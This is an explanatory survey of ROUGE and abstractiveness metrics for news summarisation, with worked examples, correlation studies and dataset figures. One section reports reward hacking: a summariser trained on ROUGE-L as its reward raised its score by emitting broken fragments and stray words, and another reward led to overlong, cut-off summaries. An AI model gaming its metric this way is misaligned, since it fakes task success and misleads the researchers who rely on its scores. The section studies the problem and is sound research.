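A bare count of the words (ROUGE-1) or bigrams (ROUGE-2) that two texts share would favour long texts, so the program divides it by length. If the reference has r n-grams, the system's summary has s, and k of them match, then:

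- recall = k / r, the share of the reference that the summary reproduces
- precision = k / s, the share of the summary that matches the reference
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which simplifies to 2k / (r + s)

F1 is an average of precision and recall that stays close to the lower of the two. Papers usually multiply it by 100 and average it over all the test articles. Repeating a word more often than the reference does adds no matches. If "storm" occurs once in the reference, a summary that uses it three times gets one match, and the extra copies only make s larger.

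ROUGE-L uses the longest common subsequence, the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. The length of that series is k, and r and s are the lengths of the two texts in words.

Lin shows why word order matters with the reference "police killed the gunman". The sentences "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with it, so ROUGE-2 gives them the same score. ROUGE-L gives them 75 and 50, because the first has three matching words in the right order and the second has only two. This is better, but 50 is still high for a sentence that reverses who killed whom.

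### A worked example

Suppose the reference is "A storm has closed three schools in Leeds", which has eight words and seven bigrams. The table shows the F1 scores of three invented system summaries.

| System summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three schools in Leeds are closed after a storm | Yes | 82.4 | 53.3 | 47.1 |
| A storm has closed three schools in London | No | 87.5 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
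| Bad weather shuts Leeds classrooms | Yes | 15.4 | 0 | 15.4 |

The sentence that starts "Three schools" has nine words, and seven of them are in the reference (all except "are" and "after"). Its recall is 7/8, its precision is 7/9, and its F1 is 14/17, or 82.4. Four of its eight bigrams match: "three schools", "schools in", "in Leeds" and "a storm". The reference has seven bigrams, so the bigram F1 is 8/15, or 53.3. For ROUGE-L, the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both is "three schools in Leeds". The words "a storm" can't extend it because they come at the start of the reference and at the end of the summary, so the score is 8/17, or 47.1.

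The London sentence matches seven of eight words and six of seven bigrams, and its longest common subsequence is seven words. It gets the highest score in every column, although its one wrong word is the one readers in Leeds or London would care about most.

ROUGE gives every word the same weight. If the reference is "A storm has closed three schools in Leeds", a summary that changes "has" to "had" loses as much on ROUGE-1 as one that changes "Leeds" to "London". On ROUGE-2 it loses more, because "has" is in the middle of the sentence and belongs to two bigrams, while "Leeds" is at the end and belongs to one. The summary with "had" therefore scores 71.4 on ROUGE-2, 14 points lower than the one with the wrong city.

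The summary about bad weather and classrooms is a fair paraphrase, but it shares only the word "Leeds" with the reference. In *ROUGE 2.0*, Kavita Ganesan (2018) tried to fix this by counting synonyms as matches. In one example, this raised the F1 score from 72.7 to 90.9 for a ROUGE variant that compares only nouns and adjectives. Synonym lists help match "shuts" with "closed", but they would not help with London.

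### A real summary with the wrong name, party and result

Fine-tuned summarisers have written sentences much like the London one. Maynez and colleagues, who had annotators mark the unsupported content in 500 such cases, show five systems' summaries of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith winning the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. The copying network of See and colleagues, trained on XSum, wrote "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith has been elected as the new mayor of London", followed by a garbled phrase about electing a Conservative MP. Goldsmith's first name, his party and the result are all wrong, and the sentence scores 45.7 on ROUGE-1, 6.1 on ROUGE-2 and 28.6 on ROUGE-L.

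These scores are consistent with a 16-word reference that shares eight words with the 19-word summary. The false sentence scores higher on ROUGE-1 than the best system in the study averaged over the 500 articles (38.4). ROUGE-2 is a better warning in this case, because only one bigram matches and the score of 6.1 is below the same network's average of 9.4.

ROUGE ranked the best of the five summaries first. It came from a system built on the language model BERT, stated that Goldsmith had been chosen to contest the mayoral election, and scored 66.7 on ROUGE-1. But the order of the bad summaries means very little. The UKIP sentence scores higher than one that has "Zac Goldwin" trying to become Labour's candidate (42.4) and one that calls Sadiq Khan a former mayor (35.3), though a reader would reject all three.

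### Settings that move the score

Two people can score the same summaries with ROUGE and get different numbers, because the program has several settings and people have written many versions of it.

ROUGE can be reported as recall or as F1. It began as a measure of recall, and from 2005 the DUC organisers used the recall of ROUGE-2 and of a variant that also counts pairs of words a few words apart. This worked because DUC limited the length of summaries. Without a limit, a system could get almost perfect recall by copying the whole article. Most papers now report the F1 of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, though *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of how researchers evaluate generated text, notes that this choice had no empirical basis.

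F1 also penalises extra content, whether or not it is useful. The summary "A storm has closed three schools in Leeds and the council expects them to reopen on Monday" has a ROUGE-1 recall of 100, but its precision is 8/17 and its F1 is 64.0, well below the London sentence. This affects any system that writes at a different length from the references. A 46-word summary that contained every word of an average XSum reference (23 words) could not score more than 66.7.

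Another setting is stemming, which removes word endings before counting, so that "closes" and "closed" match. The summary "Storm closes three schools in Leeds" gets 71.4 on ROUGE-1 without stemming and 85.7 with it.

ROUGE-L also depends on how the program splits text into sentences. In Lin's definition for longer summaries, the program compares each reference sentence with every sentence of the system's summary and collects the words that match in order. Suppose the reference is "A storm has closed three schools in Leeds. They will reopen on Monday." and a system writes the same two sentences in reverse order. The summary scores 100 if the program compares sentence by sentence. If the program treats each text as one long string, only the eight words of the longer sentence match in order, and the score falls to 61.5. The software usually relies on line breaks to find the sentences, so the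 one-highlight-per-line format of the current CNN/Daily Mail versions is useful. The problem hardly arises on XSum, where the reference is a single sentence.

These settings differ between packages, often without the user noticing. *CiteBench* (2022), a benchmark for writing the sentences in which scientific papers cite other work, compared the ROUGE code distributed by Hugging Face with a package called files2rouge. On the same task, files2rouge gave ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores about 3 points higher, mainly because it applies stemming by default and the Hugging Face code does not. Differences in how the packages split text into words and handle very common words also had some effect. Lin's original script also seems to add one to every count for n-grams longer than one word, which the published formula doesn't mention. Ganesan found this when rewriting the script in Java and left the extra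 count out.

It is hard to say how much these differences have distorted published results. *On the State of German (Abstractive) Text Summarization* (2023) re-ran German summarisation models whose weights were public and came within 0.5 ROUGE points of the reported score only once. It mentions the range of ROUGE packages as one possible cause. *Open Domain Multi-document Summarization* (2022), which tested systems that summarise several documents at once, reproduced most published scores, though a few differed by about 3 points. Neither study used CNN/Daily Mail or XSum, but 3 points is larger than most of the improvements that papers report, as the work on human ratings below shows. The safe approach is to collect every system's summaries and score them all with the same program.

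### One reference for many good summaries

Lin designed ROUGE to work with several references, and the DUC data Lin used had up to four. ROUGE scores a summary against each reference and keeps the highest score, so a summary can do well by matching any one of them. CNN/Daily Mail and XSum have a single reference per article, so the score depends on how closely a summary matches one journalist's choice of content and wording.

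People disagree a lot about what a summary should include. In *Neural Text Summarization* (2019), Kryściński and colleagues asked five people to summarise each of 100 news articles and highlight the sentences they had used. On average, 5.4 of an article's 16.6 sentences were used by at least one person, but only 0.6 were used by three or more. When the summaries had to answer three set questions, the number used by three or more people rose to 1.4. A summary can be good even if it includes different facts from the journalist's, but ROUGE will still mark it down.

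Two summaries can give the same facts in different words, which lowers their ROUGE scores against each other. One of the articles was about the glowing letters from the old Yankee Stadium, which failed to sell at Sotheby's. Two writers answered the same three questions about it, and both summaries give the day of the auction, the years the letters hung there, the owner and the lack of a sale, but one starts with the letters and the other with the auction. Scoring one against the other gives an F1 of about 47 on ROUGE-1 and 19 on ROUGE-2. The better systems of 2018 scored about 41 and 19 against the CNN/Daily Mail references. Those systems therefore could not have closed much of the gap to a perfect score, and a ROUGE-1 of 41 does not mean that a summary is 41% correct.

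Collecting more references has not reliably made ROUGE agree better with human raters. In Lin's early tests on DUC data, using several references improved agreement, though a single one was enough for the score to be useful. *Neural Text Summarization* found that agreement fell slightly when the number of references rose from one to five or ten.

A single reference also favours fine-tuned summarisers, which have learned the journalists' style. This is one reason chat models can get much lower ROUGE scores than human ratings would suggest.

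### How well ROUGE agrees with human raters

To check ROUGE, researchers ask people to rate summaries from many systems and then see whether ROUGE ranks the systems in the same order. They usually measure this with a rank correlation called Kendall's tau, which compares the two rankings on every pair of systems. Ignoring ties, tau is the number of pairs on which the rankings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs. It is 1 if they agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half, as they would by chance.

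*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) compared ROUGE scores with human ratings for 16 systems from 2017 to 2019 on 100 CNN/Daily Mail test articles. Five crowd workers and three experts who had written papers on summarisation rated each summary from 1 to 5 on four qualities. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together, consistency is agreement with the facts in the article, fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, and relevance is the choice of content. The experts discussed their larger disagreements and revised their ratings. The crowd workers' ratings had almost no correlation with the experts', so the team used only the experts'. They computed ROUGE with eleven reference summaries per article, although the dataset has only one.

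| Kendall's tau with expert ratings | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ROUGE-1 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.16 | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.26 | 0.24 |

A tau of 0.41 for relevance means that ROUGE-1 ranks about 71% of system pairs in the same order as the experts, compared with 62% for ROUGE-L. These results are fairly weak, since ROUGE compares content with content and so should be best at measuring relevance.

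The higher correlations for consistency look odd because ROUGE doesn't use the article. Fabbri and colleagues suggest that most of the models reworded very little. A model that copies long passages will rarely contradict its article, and it will also share long phrases with references that borrow from the article. Their results support this, since the average length of the passages a summary copies, which is measured without the reference, has a tau of 0.65 with consistency, higher than either ROUGE-1 or ROUGE-2. I expect the correlation to weaken on XSum, where copying is a poor strategy, and the Goldsmith example is some evidence for this.

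ROUGE can rank individual systems very differently than the experts do. Bottom-Up, an abstractive system from 2018, scored 41.2 on ROUGE-1, higher than the 39.9 of the lead baseline, which copies the first three sentences of the article. The experts rated the lead baseline higher, giving it 4.14 for relevance and 4.16 for coherence, compared with 3.38 and 2.73 for Bottom-Up.

A year earlier, *Neural Text Summarization* had also found weak agreement between ROUGE and crowd workers' ratings of summaries from 13 systems. Across all the systems, tau was between 0.25 and 0.31 for each of the same four qualities, whether ROUGE used one, five or ten references. Among the extractive systems alone, it was 0.42 to 0.49 with one reference. The raters may account for some of the weak agreement, since the crowd workers in SummEval agreed so little with the experts.

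A metric can correlate fairly well with human ratings and still miss specific kinds of error. *A Critical Look at Meta-evaluating Summarisation Evaluation Metrics* (2024) describes an experiment in which Ernst and colleagues altered summaries by swapping people's names for other names from the article and replacing every verb with its dictionary form, so that "was" became "be". Reference-based scores correlate well with the SummEval ratings for consistency and fluency, but they did not detect either change.

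#### A more favourable result

In *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020) got better results for ROUGE with a different kind of rating. They took summaries of 100 CNN/Daily Mail test articles from 25 strong systems, 11 extractive and 14 abstractive. They split each reference into single-fact statements, about 10.5 per reference. Four crowd workers per summary marked which of these facts a reader could infer from it.

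The reference summary of an article on Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto yielded 13 facts, and the raters found seven of them in the summary by BART, a fine-tuned summariser. BART left out the fact that Bayern had reached the semi-finals. The raters counted the fact that Thomas Müller was now the leading German scorer in the competition, although BART worded it differently from the reference. ROUGE cannot give credit for a paraphrase like this.

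ROUGE-2 agreed with these ratings significantly better than any of the seven other scores Bhandari and colleagues tried, both among the abstractive systems and among all 25 systems together. It stayed reliable even among the best few abstractive systems. But among the top systems from the combined extractive and abstractive group, every score stopped agreeing with the ratings, and some correlations became negative. Bhandari and colleagues did not run significance tests on this last comparison because there were too few systems.

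The ratings here measure how much of the reference a summary covers, which assumes that the journalist chose the right facts. Errors lower a rating only if they remove a fact from the list. It is easier for ROUGE to match these ratings than those of SummEval's experts, who judged each summary mainly against the article. I read the result as evidence that ROUGE-2 measures coverage of the reference fairly well among systems of the same kind, but as much weaker evidence that it identifies the best summary.

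#### How large a difference has to be

Both sets of ratings include some very good and some very bad systems, which are easy to rank. Researchers normally need to compare a new system with one that is almost as good. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, surveyed recent conference papers and found that the average improvement reported on CNN/Daily Mail was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1. With summaries and references of about 53 words each, one more matching word raises a summary's F1 by 1.9 points, so a gain of 0.5 is about one extra matching word in every four summaries.

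Deutsch and colleagues recalculated tau on the SummEval and Bhandari ratings using only pairs of systems whose ROUGE-1 scores were within 0.5 points of each other.

| Kendall's tau between ROUGE-1 and human ratings | SummEval | Bhandari and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All pairs of systems | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Pairs no more than 0.5 points apart | 0.08 | 0.0 |

ROUGE-1 was about as accurate as a coin toss at ranking two systems whose scores differed by the amounts papers usually report. BERTScore, a newer measure that uses a language model to compare words by meaning, had the same problem. On SummEval, its rank correlation with human judgements (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.77 over all pairs of systems to 0.42 on the fifth of pairs with the closest scores. ROUGE ranked systems correctly when their scores differed by 5 to 10 points, and most of its overall correlation came from those pairs.

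This evidence is limited, because only about 24 pairs on SummEval, a fifth of the total, are within 0.5 points. The human ratings are also unstable. When Deutsch and colleagues resampled the 100 rated articles, the human rankings of the systems from different samples agreed at a tau of only about 0.8 to 0.85. The true agreement for close pairs might be above zero, but nobody has shown this, and people who publish a gain of 0.5 points are relying on it.

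### What happens when a model trains on the score

ROUGE's weaknesses matter more when a system is trained to get a high score. Paulus and colleagues (2017) tested this on CNN/Daily Mail in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*. They first trained a network in the usual way, to predict the next word of each reference summary. They then used reinforcement learning, scoring the network's own summaries with ROUGE-L and making the high-scoring ones more likely.

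For 100 test articles, they also asked five crowd workers each to rate the summaries from 1 to 10 for readability and relevance.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting the reference | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L as the reward | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

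Training on ROUGE-L raised all three ROUGE scores but made the summaries much less readable. In one example, an article about the racing driver Jenson Button missing the Bahrain Grand Prix, the ROUGE-trained model's summary starts well, then breaks into fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and ends with little more than stray full stops and the words "In" and "And". It scored 50.00 on ROUGE-1, while the ordinary model's summary scored 41.58. The ordinary model's summary also had faults, including an invented trip to Azerbaijan, but it was mostly written in complete sentences.

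The fragments make sense as a way to raise the score, because ROUGE-L rewards each matching word in the right order and penalises extra words but not broken grammar. Adding a likely name or a common word can therefore help even outside a full sentence. The team also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward, which produced summaries that nearly always ran to the maximum length and often stopped mid-sentence.

Combining the two kinds of training fixed the readability problem and kept more than half of the gain in ROUGE-1. The combined model was also the best of the three on both human ratings. ROUGE can therefore be useful as a training signal, but it needs something else to keep the text readable, in this case training to imitate the references.

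In *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting* (2018), Chen and Bansal left the ROUGE-only model out of their results table because its summaries were hard to read. Their own system used a ROUGE reward only to train the part that selects sentences from the article, while a separate part rewrote them. In their test, crowd workers preferred its summaries to those of See and colleagues' network for both relevance and readability. SummEval's experts later rated Chen and Bansal's system lower than See and colleagues' for coherence, at 2.38 against 3.29, and about the same for relevance, although it was 1.4 points ahead on ROUGE-1. Rewriting each sentence separately may have made the summaries less coherent, and ROUGE barely measures whether sentences connect.

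### Why researchers kept using it

Despite all this, every paper that introduced a new summarisation model at the main computational linguistics conferences in 2021 reported ROUGE, and 69% used no other measure, according to *Repairing the Cracked Foundation*. Researchers use ROUGE partly out of habit, but there are also good reasons to use it.

ROUGE takes little enough compute to run on a whole test set, and with the same settings it gives the same score each time. Deutsch and colleagues found that scoring the whole test set instead of 100 articles cut the variance of a system's average by about 99%, and the ranking of systems hardly changed from sample to sample. Human ratings of 100 articles are far less stable. Stable scores can still be wrong, but they let a developer check every version of a model and notice quickly if a change has broken something.

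ROUGE is also good at detecting large differences between systems. Maynez and colleagues dropped a fine-tuned GPT model from their annotation study because it scored 21.8 on ROUGE-1, while the other four systems scored between 30 and 38. Small gains can also add up. Deutsch and colleagues think many of the individual improvements in the literature weren't real, but that systems did get better as scores rose over the years. SummEval's ratings fit this view, since the large pretrained models at the top of the ROUGE tables, such as BART and Pegasus, were also among those its experts rated highest.

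The newer scores available at the time were not clearly better than ROUGE. MoverScore and JS-2 had done best on the older test collections from TAC, DUC's successor, but Bhandari and colleagues found that both scores' correlation with human ratings dropped to around 0.1 for extractive systems on CNN/Daily Mail. Switching to them because of the older results would have made evaluation worse.

The most basic objection is that ROUGE is a substitute for human ratings of relevance and coherence on a five-point scale, which are already a substitute for usefulness. Ehud Reiter (2022), in *Why is ROUGE so popular*, writes that he knows of no solid evidence that ROUGE predicts how useful a summary is to someone who needs it for a task. In a student project he describes, it predicted usefulness poorly, and the little earlier work he knew of found no good correlation either. Reiter prefers tests of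 the task itself, such as one by a doctoral student of his in which doctors correct summaries of medical consultations before releasing them.

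## How abstractiveness is measured, and why XSum demands more of it

Measures of abstractiveness compare a summary with its article, whereas ROUGE compares it with a reference summary, so these measures work on journalists' summaries as well as models'. Narayan and colleagues used one of them to argue that systems can do well on CNN/Daily Mail, but not on XSum, by copying sentences from the article.

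### Counting new words and copied passages

The usual measure is the novel n-gram rate, the share of a summary's n-grams that do not occur anywhere in the article. Here is an invented article sentence to try it on:

> The council will close the town's Victorian library in March because repairs to the roof would cost £2m.

One ten-word summary, "The council will close the town's Victorian library in March", copies the start of the sentence. Another, "A historic library will shut in March over roof repairs", rewords it. It has four words that are not in the article ("a", "historic", "shut" and "over"), so its novel unigram rate is 4/10, or 40%. Of its nine bigrams, only "in March" occurs in the article, so its novel bigram rate is 8/9, or 89%.

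The rate rises with n because one new word in the middle of a sentence creates two new bigrams and three new trigrams. Reordering also creates new bigrams, such as "roof repairs", whose words both appear in the article but never side by side. The unigram rate doesn't capture this kind of rewriting, and it stays low partly because words like "the" and "in" occur in almost every article.

The rate does not account for length, so a three-word summary can easily reach 100%. This became a problem when Kryściński and colleagues used the rate as a training reward in 2018. *Point-less* (Boutkan, Rau and colleagues, 2019) points out that the reward favours very short summaries unless the developer also scales it by length.

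Grusky and colleagues proposed two other measures, coverage and density, which are based on the passages that a summary copies. Their procedure works through the summary from left to right. At each word it looks for the longest run of words, starting there, that also occurs in the article. It marks that run as a copied fragment and continues after it. If the word isn't in the article at all, the procedure skips it. A fragment can be a single word, so the reworded summary has five: "library", "will", "in March", "roof" and "repairs". The two measures are:

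- coverage = the sum of the fragment lengths / the length of the summary
- density = the sum of the squared fragment lengths / the length of the summary

For the reworded summary, coverage is (1 + 1 + 2 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.6 and density is (1 + 1 + 4 + 1 + 1)/10 = 0.8. The copied summary is one fragment of ten words, so its coverage is 10/10 = 1 and its density is 100/10 = 10.

| Summary | Novel unigrams | Novel bigrams | Coverage | Density |
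| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The council will close the town's Victorian library in March | 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 10 |
| A historic library will shut in March over roof repairs | 40% | 89% | 0.6 | 0.8 |

Coverage is 1 minus the novel unigram rate, since single words count as fragments, so it adds little to that rate. Density also reflects how long the copied fragments are. Squaring the fragment lengths gives each copied word a value equal to the length of its fragment. New words get zero, and density is the average over all the words in the summary. Grusky and colleagues give the example of a ten-word summary with copied fragments of three and four words, which has a coverage of 0.7 and a density of 2.5. If the seven copied words were scattered singly, coverage would still be 0.7 but density would fall to 0.7.

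Density depends on length, since a summary copied in one piece has a density equal to its number of words. A few extreme cases can therefore raise the average sharply. If nine summaries have a density of 2 and the tenth is a single copied passage of 50 words, the average is 6.8.

### The figures for the two datasets

Narayan and colleagues measured the novel n-gram rate of the references and scored two methods that copy sentences from the article. The lead baseline copies the first three sentences for CNN, the first four for the Daily Mail and the first one for XSum. The extractive oracle copies the sentences that score highest on ROUGE against the reference, choosing just one for XSum. A real system couldn't do this because it wouldn't have the reference, but the oracle shows how well a system could do by copying whole sentences.

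| Test set | CNN | Daily Mail | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel unigrams | 16.75% | 17.03% | 35.76% |
| Novel bigrams | 54.33% | 53.78% | 83.45% |
| Novel trigrams | 72.42% | 72.14% | 95.50% |
| Novel 4-grams | 80.37% | 80.28% | 98.49% |
| Lead baseline (ROUGE-1 / 2 / L) | 29.15 / 11.13 / 25.95 | 40.68 / 18.36 / 37.25 | 16.30 / 1.61 / 11.95 |
| Extractive oracle (ROUGE-1 / 2 / L) | 50.38 / 28.55 / 46.58 | 55.12 / 30.55 / 51.24 | 29.79 / 8.81 / 22.65 |

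These figures come from the paper's table. The text gives wider ranges for the comparison datasets, such as 47–55% for novel bigrams. The low end probably comes from Newsroom, which the table leaves out and Goyal and colleagues list at 47.5%.

The share of new words in XSum references is about twice that in CNN and Daily Mail references. This may be partly because XSum's articles are shorter and so contain fewer phrases for a summary to match by chance. The effect of length is probably small, since CNN articles are about 100 words longer than Daily Mail ones and the two have nearly the same share of new words. More than half of the bigrams in CNN and Daily Mail references are also new, because journalists shorten and rearrange sentences when they write highlights.

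The lead baseline instead measures how much of the reference's content is at the top of the article. CNN and the Daily Mail have the same novelty rates, but the lead baseline scores 11.5 points higher on the Daily Mail. Weighting the two scores by each outlet's share of the test articles gives a ROUGE-1 of about 39.6 for the combined test set, so the baseline's strength on CNN/Daily Mail comes mostly from the Daily Mail. Using the first three sentences as the baseline, Grusky and colleagues report 38.64 for the combined set and SummEval reports 39.9.

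On XSum, copying the first sentence of the article scores only slightly higher on ROUGE-1 than copying a random sentence, which scores 15.16, and slightly lower on ROUGE-2 (1.60 against 1.78). XSum uses the article's original opening sentence as the reference summary, so the baseline copies the sentence that followed it.

Some ordinary systems beat the oracle's score of 29.79 on XSum. Narayan and colleagues' network, which also received an estimate of the article's topics, scored 31.89. See and colleagues' copying network, trained on XSum, matched the oracle on ROUGE-1 and scored slightly higher on the other two measures. The same kind of network did not beat even the lead baseline on CNN/Daily Mail.

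The oracle's score is a limit only for systems that copy whole sentences. Grusky and colleagues built a different oracle, which joins all the fragments a reference shares with its article in the order they appear in the reference. On CNN/Daily Mail it scores 93.36 on ROUGE-1 and 83.19 on ROUGE-2. They didn't run it on XSum, but the novelty figures allow a rough estimate of its ROUGE-1 score. If 64% of the words in an average reference occur in the article, a text made of just those words has a recall of 64% and a precision of 100%, which gives an F1 of about 78%. Most of the words in an XSum reference are somewhere in the article, but no single sentence contains many of them.

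A text made of such fragments would not be a usable summary. Grusky and colleagues had crowd workers rate summaries of Newsroom articles for informativeness, and the joined fragments scored 2.91 out of 5, while the lead baseline scored 3.98.

### Why one copied sentence is not enough

The article about the plane on the Portuguese beach shows why copying does so badly on XSum. Its 21-word reference combines facts from four parts of the article. The deaths come from a sentence quoting the maritime authority, the emergency landing from a sentence about other reports, the type of plane from a description of video footage, and the location from the opening of the remaining text.

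Copying any one of these sentences leaves out most of the reference. The sentence about the deaths shares five words with the reference ("a" twice, "man", "and" and "after") and scores about 24 on ROUGE-1. The sentence about the landing shares four and scores about 22. Copying both would score about 32, because together they cover more of the reference. This suggests that the XSum oracle would score somewhat higher if it could pick several sentences, as it could on the other datasets, though the result would no longer be a one-sentence summary.

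Removing the opening sentence makes this worse, because that is usually the one sentence that does combine the main facts.

BBC journalists also replace specific details with general ones in their opening sentences, as when "young girl" becomes "child" in the beach example. This suits a 23-word sentence whose readers don't know the story yet, but it introduces words that aren't in the rest of the article even when the journalist adds no new facts.

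Because no sentence matches well, the oracle often chooses one that leaves out the article's main point. For the article about Zac Goldsmith's nomination, it picked a sentence listing the Liberal Democrat, Green and UKIP candidates, which scored 34.1 on ROUGE-1 without mentioning Goldsmith or the Conservatives. For an article about Dick Advocaat resigning as manager of Sunderland, it picked a sentence that scored 35.3 but said only that Newcastle were the one team below them in the table.

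To test how much this matters, Narayan and colleagues wrote two factual questions for each of 50 articles, using only the reference summary, and asked people to answer them from a system's summary without seeing the article. People answered 15.7% correctly from the oracle's sentences and 46.05% from the summaries by Narayan and colleagues' own network. They answered 97.23% correctly from the references, which was almost guaranteed because the questions came from them. The network led the oracle by about 30 percentage points on this test, compared with two points on ROUGE-1.

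### New words can be wrong, and so can copied ones

XSum requires new words, but using them may not show skill at rewording, because the novelty rate counts a good paraphrase and an invented fact in the same way. If the library summary gave the wrong month, as in "A historic library will shut in April over roof repairs", its novel unigram rate would rise from 40% to 50% and its novel bigram rate from 89% to 100%, so the false summary would count as more abstractive than the true one. The wrong first name in a real XSum output, "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith", also counts as a new word.

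In XSum's reference summaries, 83% of bigrams do not appear in the article. Some of these come from facts stated only in the opening sentence, which XSum removes from the article and uses as the summary, so they cannot be paraphrased from the remaining text. XSum's novelty figures therefore overstate how much rewording the task requires.

A low novelty rate doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention* (Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan, 2019) examines summaries by See and colleagues' network, trained on CNN/Daily Mail. One says that the video game Space Invaders "was developed in japan 's corridors of power". According to the article, the game was developed in Japan, and UFOs were now being discussed in Japan's corridors of power. The network joined the two passages at the word "japan". Every unigram, bigram and trigram in the sentence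 occurs in the article, so its novelty rate is zero for all three.

In another case, the network cut a sentence short, which turned officials' advice not to eat Blue Bell ice cream made at one plant in Oklahoma into advice not to eat any Blue Bell products. Chawla and colleagues had three people check 100 summaries. A majority found factual errors in 8 of them, and 22 had incomplete sentences.

Even so, more copying generally makes summaries more accurate. In *Evaluating the tradeoff between abstractiveness and factuality in abstractive summarization*, Dreyer, Liu and colleagues (2023) constrained a model's output to make it reword more and more, and had people check the results against the articles. Factual accuracy generally fell as abstractiveness rose. *To Point or Not to Point* (2021) did something similar with See and colleagues' network, which explicitly switches between copying a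 word from the article and choosing one from its own vocabulary. When forced to choose its own words, the network managed only simple paraphrases and introduced errors. On a dataset with more abstractive references it rarely copied, but its ability to rephrase was just as limited, so its high novelty rate there mainly reflected the training data.

*BLooP* made a Llama model less abstractive on CNN/Daily Mail by steering it towards bigrams from the article. The summaries contained fewer novel n-grams and were more faithful according to both human raters and automatic measures, with no loss of readability. A slightly larger share of the remaining novel n-grams also occurred in the reference, so the new wording that the model lost was probably the less useful part.

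### How much different models copy

Fine-tuned summarisers learn from their training data how much to copy from the article. See and colleagues' network is the clearest case because it has been trained on both datasets. The table gives Narayan and colleagues' figures for how much of its output came straight from the article.

| Share of the network's n-grams that occur in the article | Trained on CNN/Daily Mail | Trained on XSum |
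| --- | --- | --- |
| Unigrams | 99% | 73% |
| Bigrams | 95% | 27% |
| Trigrams | 90% | 10% |
| 4-grams | more than 85% | 4% |

On CNN/Daily Mail, the network copied far more than the reference summaries it was trained on. About 46% of the bigrams in the references occur in the article, compared with 95% of those in the network's summaries. Chawla and colleagues found that it copied 30% of its sentences whole. At test time it gave copying an average weight of 83% for each word, and generating from its own vocabulary 17%. Boutkan and colleagues suggest that the network learns early in training to rely on copying because it is easy, and then never properly learns to generate its own words.

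A model largely keeps the level of abstractiveness it learned in training when it summarises articles from another dataset. In *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) ran a BART model trained on CNN/Daily Mail on articles from both datasets, and about 97% of the words in its summaries came from the article each time. A Pegasus model trained on XSum wrote summaries in which 32% of the words were new on XSum and 25% on CNN/Daily Mail, where only 17% of the words in the reference summaries are new.

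An instruction-tuned model that has not been trained on these datasets has no such house style to imitate. Goyal and colleagues tested two instruction-tuned models, along with a separate version of BRIO for each dataset, on their 100 BBC articles and 100 CNN articles. The instruction-tuned models were T0, whose training tasks included standard summarisation datasets, and text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3. The GPT-3 prompts asked for three-sentence summaries of the CNN articles and one-sentence summaries of the BBC articles, and did not mention wording.

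| Novel unigrams / bigrams | CNN articles | BBC articles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRIO | 12.1% / 36.2% | 24.6% / 61.2% |
| T0 | 16.4% / 45.2% | 26.3% / 66.7% |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 16.3% / 40.7% | 16.4% / 42.3% |

BRIO and T0 reworded much more on the BBC articles, while GPT-3 wrote in the same way for both sets. GPT-3 was more abstractive than BRIO on the CNN articles and much less abstractive on the BBC ones. For example, a CNN article on mortgages said the Federal Reserve had been "seeking to tame inflation". GPT-3 wrote that it was acting "in an effort to control inflation", while BRIO mostly repeated figures and phrases from the article.

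All three systems received complete BBC articles, including the opening sentence. This probably explains why BRIO's 24.6% is well below the 35.76% of XSum's references, since words from the opening sentence now count as copied.

Zhang and colleagues compared what appears to be the same GPT-3 model with freelance writers. Each wrote summaries of about 50 words for 50 articles from each dataset, with XSum's opening sentences restored. All six writers avoided copying, though nobody had told them to.

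| | Coverage | Density |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction-tuned GPT-3 | 0.92 | 12.1 |
| Freelance writers | 0.81 | 2.07 |

A density of 12.1 means that, on average, each word in a GPT-3 summary belonged to a copied passage of about 12 words. For the reason given above, a few summaries that copied very long passages may account for part of this figure.

Zhang and colleagues also examined ten pairs of summaries by hand, noting how each sentence reused the article. Both the writers and GPT-3 often combined sentences, but the writers far more often replaced words with synonyms and made details more general or more specific. GPT-3 sometimes copied a whole sentence, which the writers never did.

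The two studies' figures for GPT-3 differ. A coverage of 0.92 means about 8% of the summary's words are new, half the 16% that Goyal and colleagues found. The studies used different prompts and articles, and may also have split the text into words differently. A gap of several points between figures from different papers is therefore weak evidence that the models differ.

### Newer models

The drop in density since then is too large to explain this way. *SCURank* measured the CNN/Daily Mail summaries by its nine models, all from 2023 and 2024. Their coverage averaged 0.83 and their density 2.70, close to the freelance writers' 0.81 and 2.07. The comparison is approximate, because the writers' figures are identical to Zhang and colleagues' and so probably cover articles from both datasets. The models' summaries were also longer, averaging 86 words in the training material, which would tend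 to raise density.

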